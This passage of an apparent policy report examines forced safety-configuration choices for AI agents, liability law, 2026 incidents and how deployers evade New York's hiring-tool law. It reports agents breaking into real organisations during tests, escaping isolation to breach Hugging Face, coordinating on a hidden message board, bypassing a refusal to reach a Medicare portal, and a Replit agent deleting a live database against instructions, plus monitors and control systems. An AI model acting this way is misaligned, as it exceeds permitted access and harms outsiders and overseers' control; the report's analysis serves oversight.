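In a 1947 American case, Judge Learned Hand suggested that it is negligent to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. With the strict filter, staff would have to check 40 letters in every 500. At $2 a letter, that costs $80 and prevents about two leaks. If a leak causes $100 of harm on average, the insurer saved $80 by exposing its customers to $200 of expected harm, which looks careless. If the average is $25, the expected harm is only $50 and the insurer's choice looks reasonable. Courts rarely calculate this literally, but the record contains most of the numbers they would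 need.

This gives lawyers a reason to advise their clients to write down as little as possible. The list of things Adeyemi doesn't understand would probably be cut first. A rule that requires reasons therefore has to address the fear that giving honest ones will lead to losing a lawsuit.

If the customer also sued the developer, the developer could use the record to blame the insurer for turning down the strict filter. CISA complains that manufacturers do much the same to their customers after a breach. Blaming the insurer is fair if the developer explained the risk and the strict filter worked, but much less fair if the filter blocked so many ordinary letters that few customers could use it. The record should therefore include what the developer told the insurer about each option, so that a court can judge both the developer and the insurer.

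### Product liability in Europe

Careful records matter less where liability is strict, meaning that the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), extends strict liability to software. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive covers cloud services and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

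The new EU Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states must pass their own laws by that date. In late October, Germany was well advanced and Spain was at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Britain has no such law yet, but its Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on treating software and AI as products.

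Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, or the loss of personal data files. The insurer couldn't recover its own losses on false claims in this way. The customer whose address leaked could claim if, for example, a violent former partner used it to find and injure her. For the leak alone, she would have to rely on other law, such as data protection law.

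The directive treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. So if the insurer's engineers built the claims agent, the insurer could be liable as its manufacturer, and the model's developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component. The developer has a defence if the agent is defective because of its design. A record showing that the insurer chose the weaker filter would be strong evidence for that defence.

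Sometimes both companies will be at fault. Each can then be liable to the customer for the full amount, and whichever pays can try to recover some of it from the other. The record would matter most in the dispute between the companies. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the customer, so a clause on the setup screen saying the deployer accepts all risk wouldn't affect her claim.

An insurer that bought a finished agent would usually be in a better position, because it would become a manufacturer only if it made a substantial modification. Where product-safety rules don't define that term, it means a change to the product's performance, purpose or type that the original manufacturer hadn't foreseen and that raises the risk or creates a new hazard. Giving the agent a new payment tool might count, but choosing an option on the seller's own form seems unlikely to, because the seller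 must have foreseen that choice.

The directive also has a defence for defects that result from obeying the law. If a fixed mandate had required the medium filter, the insurer might be able to use this defence. Under a forced choice it probably couldn't, since the law would have let it choose the strict filter.

Keeping no record is also risky. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. According to A&O Shearman, in Germany the order can cover documents that the defendant has to compile from existing information, and it can extend to outsiders such as software suppliers. An insurer whose settings were scattered across five systems might therefore have to assemble the record during a lawsuit.

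Italy has gone further for claims that don't depend on a defective product. Its Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, lets courts order disclosure of system logs, risk documents and information about human oversight in any civil claim over damage from an AI system, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. If a party refuses without good reason, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. If damage follows a breach of the AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused it unless the defendant shows otherwise. Complying with the AI Act doesn't by itself protect a company from liability.

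No equivalent applies across the whole EU. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that socialist and green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new law, arguing that AI companies should answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly covers what companies must do before any harm occurs. Whether a victim gets paid still depends largely on the product directive and national law.

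### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, mentions cases in which AI coaxed children into harming themselves.

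The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition in California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* "narrow but targeted", and the text supports that reading. Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and they can present evidence that someone else was at fault. The section doesn't require anyone to keep a record.

If the leaked address led to a lawsuit in California, AB 316 would prevent the insurer from blaming the agent. The insurer could still argue that nobody could have predicted the leak, though its own test results would make that difficult. The developer could use the record to argue that the insurer was mostly at fault. AB 316 makes configuration records more important because it focuses the argument on what each company chose.

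### Should a good record limit liability?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some liability if the company meets stated conditions. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes one for AI agents as part of a mathematical model in which the people an agent affects help decide whether it may run. These people contribute money for or against the agent, and the model gives more weight to many small contributions than to one large one. If support is high enough, the agent gets a signed licence for a limited amount of computing power.

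The deployer also posts a bond, a sum it loses if the agent causes harm. With the symbols simplified, its payoff is

D(π − BH) − U(1 − I) − k

D is 1 if the agent has permission to run and 0 if it doesn't. π is the deployer's benefit from running it, B is the bond, and H is 1 if an inquiry finds that the agent caused harm. U is the deployer's ordinary liability, which has no upper limit. I is 1 if the agent stayed within its authorised limits, which makes the U term zero, and k is the cost of posting the bond.

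Suppose the insurer posts a bond of $200,000 and its agent causes $1.5 million of harm to customers. If the agent kept to its authorised settings, the insurer loses $200,000. If an engineer had quietly raised the payment limit, the insurer is liable for the full $1.5 million.

The main argument for a cap is that deployers would want to take part. Chandra and colleagues think a company has little reason to accept outside control of its agent unless it gets something in return. A cap would also make the risk easier to insure, which could matter a lot to a small deployer. And deployers would be less afraid to write things down. Adeyemi could record that the medium filter had leaked two addresses without risking an unlimited award.

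The people who are harmed bear the cost. In the example, customers lose $1.5 million and the insurer gives up $200,000, so someone other than the insurer has to bear the remaining $1.3 million. In the model, only people who contributed money against the agent beforehand, and who the inquiry then finds were harmed, receive the bond. Taken literally, this rule would give nothing to a customer who had never heard of the vote.

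A liability cap also weakens the reason to do more than the rules require. Suppose an extra check costs $30,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of the $1.5 million accident from 5% to 1%. With full liability, the check saves the insurer an expected $60,000 a year, so it is worth buying. With liability capped at $200,000, it saves only $8,000, and the insurer would do better to skip it.

Proof is another difficulty. Chandra and colleagues would apply the cap only where hardware attestation confirms that the agent stayed within its limits. Attestation can establish which model ran and which tools it used, but a court or auditor still has to decide whether the agent did any harm. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from the scheme.

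Their limits also come partly from outsiders, whereas a deployer sets its own limits in a configuration record. If staying within those limits were enough, the insurer could let its agent make payments of up to $50,000 without approval and be protected whatever the agent did within them. A safe harbour based on the record would need either a strict minimum standard or someone independent to approve the settings.

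European law mostly rules out such a cap. The product directive bars national laws and contracts from limiting what a manufacturer owes an injured person. A member state could perhaps offer protection against other claims, such as negligence. California's legislature would have more freedom, because AB 316 removes one defence but doesn't prevent the state from creating another.

A weaker form of protection seems easier to defend. In a negligence case, the court could presume that the insurer took reasonable care if its record was complete before launch, its tests matched the agent's real work, and the logs showed that the agent had run on the recorded settings. The customer could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the strict filter would have cost almost nothing, and could still recover her full loss if she won. Lawmakers could also let regulators read the list of things the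 decision-maker didn't understand but bar it from civil trials, as long as the customer could still get the underlying test results.

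## Would the requirement have prevented the AI incidents of 2026?

The requirement would not have prevented most of the AI incidents of 2026. In the best-documented ones, agents broke into real organisations' computers while developers were testing or training the agents, so a rule about customers' deployments would not have applied. A rule that also covered developers' own work might have prevented some of these break-ins, mainly those that began with a setting nobody had checked.

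The incidents involve three kinds of failure. In the first, nobody has noticed how the system is really configured, and a forced choice might reveal it. In the second, somebody knowingly chose a risky setting, and a forced choice would only record that decision. In the third, somebody turned on the right safeguard but it failed, so choosing it again would change nothing. The insurer, for example, could pay false claims because its test agent still has the live bank password, because a director decided not to require approval, or because the approval software has a bug.

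### A connection nobody knew was open

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside security firm. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. When Claude came across real companies, it mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

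Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of one company's live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

A forced choice about internet access might not have helped by itself. Both companies thought the connection was closed, so whoever filled in the form would have entered "no internet", and Anthropic would have had a signed record that was wrong. The access gate would also have needed to act on the answer, either by cutting the connection itself or by trying to reach an outside address and blocking the test if it got through. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped expose the problem.

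A form might also have caught that the instructions didn't limit where Claude could look for the hidden text. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had specified which systems were in scope. If the form had required a list of permitted targets, an engineer would have had to name each practice computer, and might then have noticed that the invented company in one exercise shared its name with a real website.

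Anthropic had also left off its usual safeguards, this time on purpose, to measure what the models could do without them. It says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. If so, a customer who didn't choose a safety configuration would have been better protected than Anthropic's testers.

Meta reported a similar incident. Eduard Kovacs, an editor at the trade site SecurityWeek, writes that Meta's and Anthropic's cases all came from testing by Irregular. A rule for tests would therefore have to state whether the model's owner or the company that builds the test environment makes the choice. If each can assume that the other has closed the connection, the form will do little to ensure that either has. It would be safer to make one named person responsible for the whole test.

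OpenAI also had an unnoticed network misconfiguration in September, and a model in training used it to reach the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, and it found them only when it reviewed old test records in July. Monitoring won't reveal a wrong setting before a test starts, but it can greatly reduce how long the setting can do damage.

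### Settings chosen on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, knowingly carried out 122 test runs with internet access on and the safety classifiers off, and 19 unsanctioned actions followed. The models involved were Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*.

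Requiring a choice would not have changed these settings, because AISI had already chosen them. It would have entered "internet on, classifiers off" and gone ahead. The form might have prompted someone to consider an alternative, such as a simulated internet, but an institute whose job is testing models had probably already considered that.

Testers also have a decent reason to use such settings. If they leave the classifiers on, they learn how well the classifiers work but may learn little about the model behind them. Anthropic gives much the same reason for its own tests, but adds that removing safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained. It also notes that internet access makes a test both more realistic and more dangerous, and wants a wider discussion of how to weigh the two. A fixed mandate could ban testers from combining live internet access with disabled classifiers.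 That ban would have prevented the 19 actions, but AISI would not have found out that the models were prone to them.

Internet access was apparently deliberate in the Medicare case too, since the task required it. In June, an OpenAI agent was researching Australia's public spending on medicines. After a government body refused it some data, the agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* quotes OpenAI as saying this happened during an internal evaluation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

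The harm was small. The agent saw unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). But OpenAI didn't notice the intrusion until August and didn't tell the government until 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened.

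Anyone filling in a form for this agent would have had to allow internet access. A list of approved websites would have been difficult to write, because the research was meant to find out where the figures were. Specifying what the agent should do when a website refuses a request would have been more useful. Hardly anyone would openly choose to let the agent look for a way around the refusal, so a ban on doing so belongs in the floor. A supplier would still have to get the agent to obey, and a written instruction to stop is much weaker than software that cuts the agent off.

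### Isolation that failed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. They were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had tested this isolation and that the agents got past it through previously unknown software flaws.

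If OpenAI had been required to complete a configuration form, an engineer would have recorded internet access as off, which would have been correct as far as anyone could tell. Even testing the connection before the run started would probably have shown it was closed. Requiring a choice does not prevent this kind of failure. OpenAI's remedy was better isolation, which is an engineering task.

Safeguards mattered as well as isolation. OpenAI had deliberately run the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same test by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it hadn't applied them to this test.

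OpenAI doesn't say whether someone chose to leave the monitors off or nobody considered them. If nobody considered them, a compulsory monitoring setting could have led an engineer to turn them on. But if someone had decided against monitoring because of the expense, the form would have recorded that decision and the test would have gone ahead as before.

Monitoring would probably have given OpenAI time to act. Business Today reports that when the company replayed the incident with its expanded monitoring, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This test somewhat favors the monitoring, because OpenAI built the system after the incident and had used what it learned to improve its monitors. The monitors it had in early July might have done worse, and someone would still have had to respond to the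 alert.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the tests. In late May, one of its teams noticed that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the security team fixed the faults it knew about and OpenAI restarted the tests. The leaders of that response didn't know about the agents' improvised message board. A rule requiring a new safety-configuration choice after any unauthorised internet access might have halted the tests in May, but only if the team that noticed the access had reported it to someone who could halt them.

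The agents' persistence was also a large part of the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. The main participants were agents allowed to spend a great deal of effort on a task. A limit on effort, or a way to give up, might therefore have mattered as much as the network settings, but few people drafting a list of compulsory safety settings in the spring of 2026 would have included either.

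### A customer's deleted database

None of these organisations was an ordinary deployer like the insurer. One well-documented failure at an ordinary customer happened in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The database included records on more than 1,200 executives, though he later recovered the data.

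The relevant setting was whether the agent could alter live data. Lemkin had made that choice in a written instruction to the agent, but nothing in the software enforced it. The agent was working on the same database as the finished application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was introducing automatic separation of test and live databases, as well as a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

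A customer-only rule would have covered this case and might well have prevented the deletion. If Replit had been required to offer a "read only" setting and make Lemkin choose, he would almost certainly have picked it while he wanted no changes. But separating the databases for everyone, as Replit did afterward, protects customers without requiring them to choose. The case therefore supports a safe default at least as strongly as a forced choice.

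Both Anthropic and Lemkin put a limit in the instructions and relied on it, although the software allowed the agent to go further. If the insurer's configuration record lists the agent as using dummy payments, somebody should check that it can't reach the real account.

### Should the rule cover tests and training?

A rule that covered only customers' use would have applied to almost none of the cases above. The usual reason for exempting internal use is that a developer can be trusted to experiment on its own premises, but in 2026 such experiments harmed outsiders who had never agreed to take part. That is a strong argument for covering internal use too.

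Requiring a separate choice for every test run would be impractical because there are so many runs. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of them and found the break-ins in six. Spending one minute on the settings for each run would have taken 2,350 hours, more than a year of one person's working time, and by the end that person would surely have been approving settings without reading them. It would make more sense to require one choice for each test environment and have the gate apply it to every run there.

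Tests also need settings that a rule for customers would forbid. If the floor required classifiers to stay on, testers couldn't find out what a model can do without them. The floor for tests could instead make the settings depend on each other. A tester could turn the classifiers off if the internet connection was closed and somebody had confirmed that it was, or could leave the connection open if live monitoring was running and a named person could stop the test. AISI could still have run its experiment under such a floor by taking those precautions.

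A developer that tests its own model controls its own access, since no separate supplier can refuse it. OpenAI has nevertheless built something close to an internal gate, called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the system gives every research job an identifier. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it sends Control Room a request, which is denied if somebody has stopped the job. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification.

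Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to stop a job, because the software briefly stores permissions. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research stops until it recovers, and OpenAI planned to extend this to its other work. OpenAI also looks for jobs that bypass the system. This shows that a developer can make its own use of a model depend on a written justification. Control Room also goes beyond a forced choice, because somebody has to approve the justification. It is much harder for an outsider to judge how good the justifications are.

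OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, also calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that these guidelines cover neither internal nor external deployment. A rule that applied only to customers would instead leave out training. Australia's planned law would cover both training and deployment for frontier developers. Piper Alderman reports that it would require security controls "across all stages of development and deployment".

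### What OpenAI changed by November

OpenAI made its first changes in the summer. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused research in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access, and assessed individual jobs before letting them resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also extended monitoring to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff who receive an alert about a likely serious violation must pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Running the models with this monitoring takes about 20% more computing power.

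The September incident led to another pause. In October, OpenAI said it had resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The internet ban is a fixed mandate, although a network fault could still let a model reach the internet.

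Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports his claim that this monitoring let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. Reporting within 48 hours is far better than 12 weeks, but the access still happened.

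OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for each stage. Models in research stay in isolated environments, models in internal use are tested for alignment and closely monitored, and products for customers have protections against misuse and misalignment.

Most of this rests on OpenAI's own account, though outside checks are starting. The company has signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that figure yet.

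### Verdicts

The public cases aren't a representative sample of AI failures. Large developers under political pressure searched their records and published what they found, while an ordinary business whose agent overpays claims has little reason to tell anyone. A forced choice is best suited to catching settings that nobody noticed, and these could be much more common among such businesses. The confidence ratings below are judgements based mainly on the companies' own accounts.

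| Case | Setting that mattered most | Who set it, and was it deliberate? | Would a customer-only rule have applied? | Would a rule that also covered tests and training have prevented it? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Internet access and the list of permitted targets | Anthropic and Irregular, by mistake | No | Probably, if the gate tested the connection; a form alone might not have | Medium |
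| Meta's incident in Irregular's testing | Possibly internet access | Unclear | No | Possibly, if the cause was the same as in Anthropic's case | Low |
| AISI's 122 test runs | Internet on, classifiers off | AISI, deliberately | Only if outside testers count as customers | No, it would have documented the choice | High |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Isolation and monitoring | OpenAI; the isolation failed, and it is unclear whether anyone chose to leave the monitors off | No | Not by fixing the isolation, but compulsory monitoring might have allowed staff to stop the agents in time | Medium |
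| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Internet access and the response to a refusal | OpenAI; the access was apparently deliberate | No | Probably not, unless the floor included live monitoring | Low |
| OpenAI's September training incident | A network setting | OpenAI, by mistake | No | Possibly, if the gate tested the connection thoroughly | Low |
| Replit's deleted database | Permission to change live data | Replit's design allowed it, against the customer's instructions | Yes | Probably, if Replit had to offer a read-only setting; a safe default would have worked too | Medium |

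## How would deployers avoid making a real choice?

Most deployers that wanted to avoid a real choice could do so without bypassing an access gate, by filling in the form with somebody else's answers or deciding that the rule doesn't cover them. The best evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which has regulated hiring software since July 2023. Few employers have published what the law requires, but outsiders can't tell how many of the others are breaking it.

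### New York's hiring law

The law covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), lists three conditions for using such a tool. The tool must have had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit must be public, and candidates must have received certain notices. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

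The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American discrimination law, but Local Law 144 only requires the employer to publish the number.

This resembles a forced choice only in the text of the law, which forbids use until certain documents exist. No access gate enforces that rule, so the software runs whether or not anyone has audited it.

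For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues sent 155 Cornell students to look for the documents in autumn 2023. The students searched as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could have missed some documents. The researchers also wrote to the employers and received two more audits.

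The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. Some may have had no such tool, not known about the law, or still been looking for an auditor. Others may have sent the notice by email, or put the documents where nobody could find them. An employer could also have kept an unfavourable audit private, or decided that its tool fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can count only the employers that comply.

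The definition gives employers a lot of control over whether the law applies to them. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how their staff use it. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

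Employers also had a reason not to publish bad results, since a rejected applicant could use them in a discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that level. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and didn't post it. One employer took down an audit that showed low ratios in two demographic areas, though it may have stopped using the tool.

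The largest fine for a full year is $547,500 if each day counts as one violation. If publishing an audit would add $50,000 to an employer's expected legal costs, not publishing would be cheaper unless the chance of that fine was above about 9%. When the study came out, the researchers knew of no complaints to the city.

Later evidence suggests that the chance was low. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's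 recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

An access gate would deal with missing documents, because an employer that filed nothing could not use the tool. It would do less about flawed ones. The 32 companies had all published something, and a more careful reader still found many problems. A gate would also give deployers a stronger reason to avoid being covered by the rule.

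### Deciding that the rule doesn't apply

The insurer could try the argument that many New York employers seem to have used. If a claims handler clicks to approve every payment the agent proposes, the insurer could declare that the agent only assists a human decision, so a rule about agents that make payments doesn't cover it. The approval times would show whether this was true, because a handler who approves nearly everything within a few seconds is deciding very little.

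One remedy is to make deployers that think they are exempt file a signed statement explaining why, as federal agencies must now do for some hiring tools. In New York City, employers with no covered tool and employers that ignore the law both post nothing, so the two look the same. If exempt employers had to file an explanation, any employer that posted and filed nothing would be violating the law, and a false explanation would be evidence against it. But someone would have to review the explanations, and the city's department struggled with 32 audits.

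A rule could instead cover systems based on what they can do. It would then apply to any agent with access to a payment tool, however closely staff supervised it. Deployers would find this harder to dispute, but the rule would also cover an agent that can only refund a four-dollar delivery charge.

Lawmakers can narrow a law's scope themselves. SHRM, the American association for human resources staff, reports that an early version of Local Law 144 covered most automated hiring tools and that its scope changed late in drafting. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book on hiring algorithms, told SHRM that the law was "absolutely toothless" and blamed the discretion it gives employers.

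Public bodies get similar discretion. New York City relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesperson replied that its March report listed a record number of tools, but without an independent inventory, nobody can tell whether reporting improved or agencies used more tools. The state government had no inventory either when the Comptroller examined four of its agencies, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*.

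### Copying the answers

A deployer that accepts the rule applies to it can still copy another company's answers. The 18 employers in the Cornell study had posted only 13 different audit reports because some had used their tool vendor's report. The city lets employers use data from other users of the same tool only if they contribute their own, and each employer must publish its own report.

Helpful documents can also be easy to copy. METR (2025), the research group that has agreed to assess OpenAI's training, published a template safety framework for developers and put it in the public domain. It contains placeholders that developers must fill in and example wording that a hurried developer can leave unchanged. METR cautions that the document doesn't necessarily represent its ideal framework.

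If a supplier offered a worked example with a $1,000 payment limit, many insurers would probably end up with the same limit and the same sentence explaining it. A template may suit a small deployer well, so matching settings don't prove carelessness. It is more suspicious when the reasons also match, particularly if a firm with six handlers mentions "one handler" in its explanation.

The form could ask for facts that only the deployer has, such as its average claim and the largest overnight loss it could absorb, and show them beside the limit. That would help an insurer notice a limit with two extra zeros, which the gate's mechanical check would pass. But a deployer can invent these facts, and the supplier can't easily check them.

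### Letting an intermediary choose

Small businesses often buy AI through a software integrator, a contractor that connects a model to the programs they already use. An integrator might build one claims agent and sell it to 200 small insurers. If the integrator holds the account with the model's supplier, it counts as the only customer, and its one choice at the gate unlocks the agent for all 200 insurers. The insurers could use the agent without knowing that there was a payment setting.

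Something similar has happened with a model's own behaviour. In 2025 Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to satisfy Chinese content rules, and released the result for anyone to use. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, reports that the new version avoids "toxic and harmful speech, politically sensitive content, and incitement to illegal behavior". DeepSeek doesn't appear to have taken part. A business that picks this version because its name includes "safe" gets protections that Huawei and the university chose to meet a government's requirements, and that have little to do with whether an agent should pay a claim.

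A supplier could detect when an integrator has chosen for its clients by checking whether many businesses share a configuration or a named decision-maker. It could then issue each business its own credential and require it to confirm the few settings that depend on its work, while the integrator still handles the technical filters. But an integrator usually has its clients' passwords and could confirm the settings for them. Some clients would want that, having hired the integrator because they didn't understand the settings.

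If the whole duty falls on the final user, though, that user may have to answer for a system it can't examine. Local Law 144 regulates employers, although most of them lease their tools from vendors that train and maintain the models. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's software and training data. This lack of access is another reason to divide the settings between supplier and deployer.

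### Letting an AI system fill in the form

The insurer could also have a chatbot fill out its configuration record. An agent with access to the administrator's account could even choose its own permissions.

The nearest real example is a more respectable product, ITACA_144, which helps employers comply with Local Law 144. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company, Eticas, makes the software, describe it in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Software suits this job because much of the required audit is arithmetic on hiring data. But a payment limit depends on how much risk the insurer wants to take, and a program can't set one until someone has decided that.

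A record submitted seconds after the form opens, or from a program's login instead of a person's, was probably not written by a person. Fluent reasons that contradict the numbers beside them are another sign. The supplier could accept the final choice only from a person's login and ask the named decision-maker a question or two, similar to the understanding checks that Barrett and colleagues propose for safety decisions. The decision-maker could still use a chatbot to answer them.

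A ban on AI help would be excessive. A chatbot might notice that a claims director forgot to set a daily limit, and she could then make a better decision than she would have made alone. The rule should require her to be able to explain the limit, even if the chatbot typed it.

### Widening the job and loosening the settings

A deployer can make a choice that looks honest and later use the system for more than the choice covered. The insurer might declare that its agent sorts incoming claims for staff, which sounds harmless and calls for few protections. Six months later, the same agent might be writing to customers to refuse their claims. This risk is plausible, but there seems to be no documented case of a deployer doing this to get round a safety rule.

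A gate can catch new work that needs a new tool. But an agent that drafts letters can move from acknowledgements to refusals with the tools it already has. To catch that, an auditor would have to compare a sample of its letters with the declared purpose. Under a strict rule on widening that purpose, deployers would also learn to declare something vague at the start, such as "customer correspondence", which covers almost anything. The form could counter this by including a question about what the agent may not do.

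A setting can also change substantially through small steps that never trigger a new choice. Suppose a rule requires a fresh choice whenever a payment limit rises by more than 25%. An insurer that raises a $1,000 limit by 20% every month never triggers the rule, and after six months the limit is about $2,986. Each increase may have had a good reason, such as a busy holiday season, but nobody asked whether the agent should pay nearly $3,000 unsupervised.

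The remedy for drift is to measure every change from the last limit that someone justified. If the limit starts at $1,000, a second rise that brings it to $1,440 is a total increase of 44% and would require a new decision. The pattern would be visible in the run-time log. But a low threshold interrupts people often, and the approval prompts of coding agents suggest that people would soon agree to everything. An insurer may also have to pay many large claims quickly after a storm. A temporary increase that expires after a week would handle this better than a permanent one, provided that the insurer can't renew it indefinitely.

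### Models without a provider

If a deployer uses an open-weight model, no company is there to operate the gate. The insurer could download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, install it on its own servers and connect it to the claims inbox. The model would then run without any filters that Z.ai applies to its own online service. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* calls guardrails on open-weight models "trivial to remove" and points out that a developer can't take a model back after releasing it.

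The insurer wouldn't lose much ability by switching. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The estimated lags for cybersecurity are a little longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October. AISI put GLM-5.2, the version before GLM-5.3, four to seven months behind in its own tests, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's general estimate, the lag would be nearer eight months, which would still make little difference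 to an insurer sorting travel claims.

A downloaded model still has whatever caution its developer trained into it. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop cyberattacks and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. But it appeared potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese models CAISI had tested. The insurer needs that resistance to guard against instructions hidden in emails, but an open model still has no payment limit until somebody writes one.

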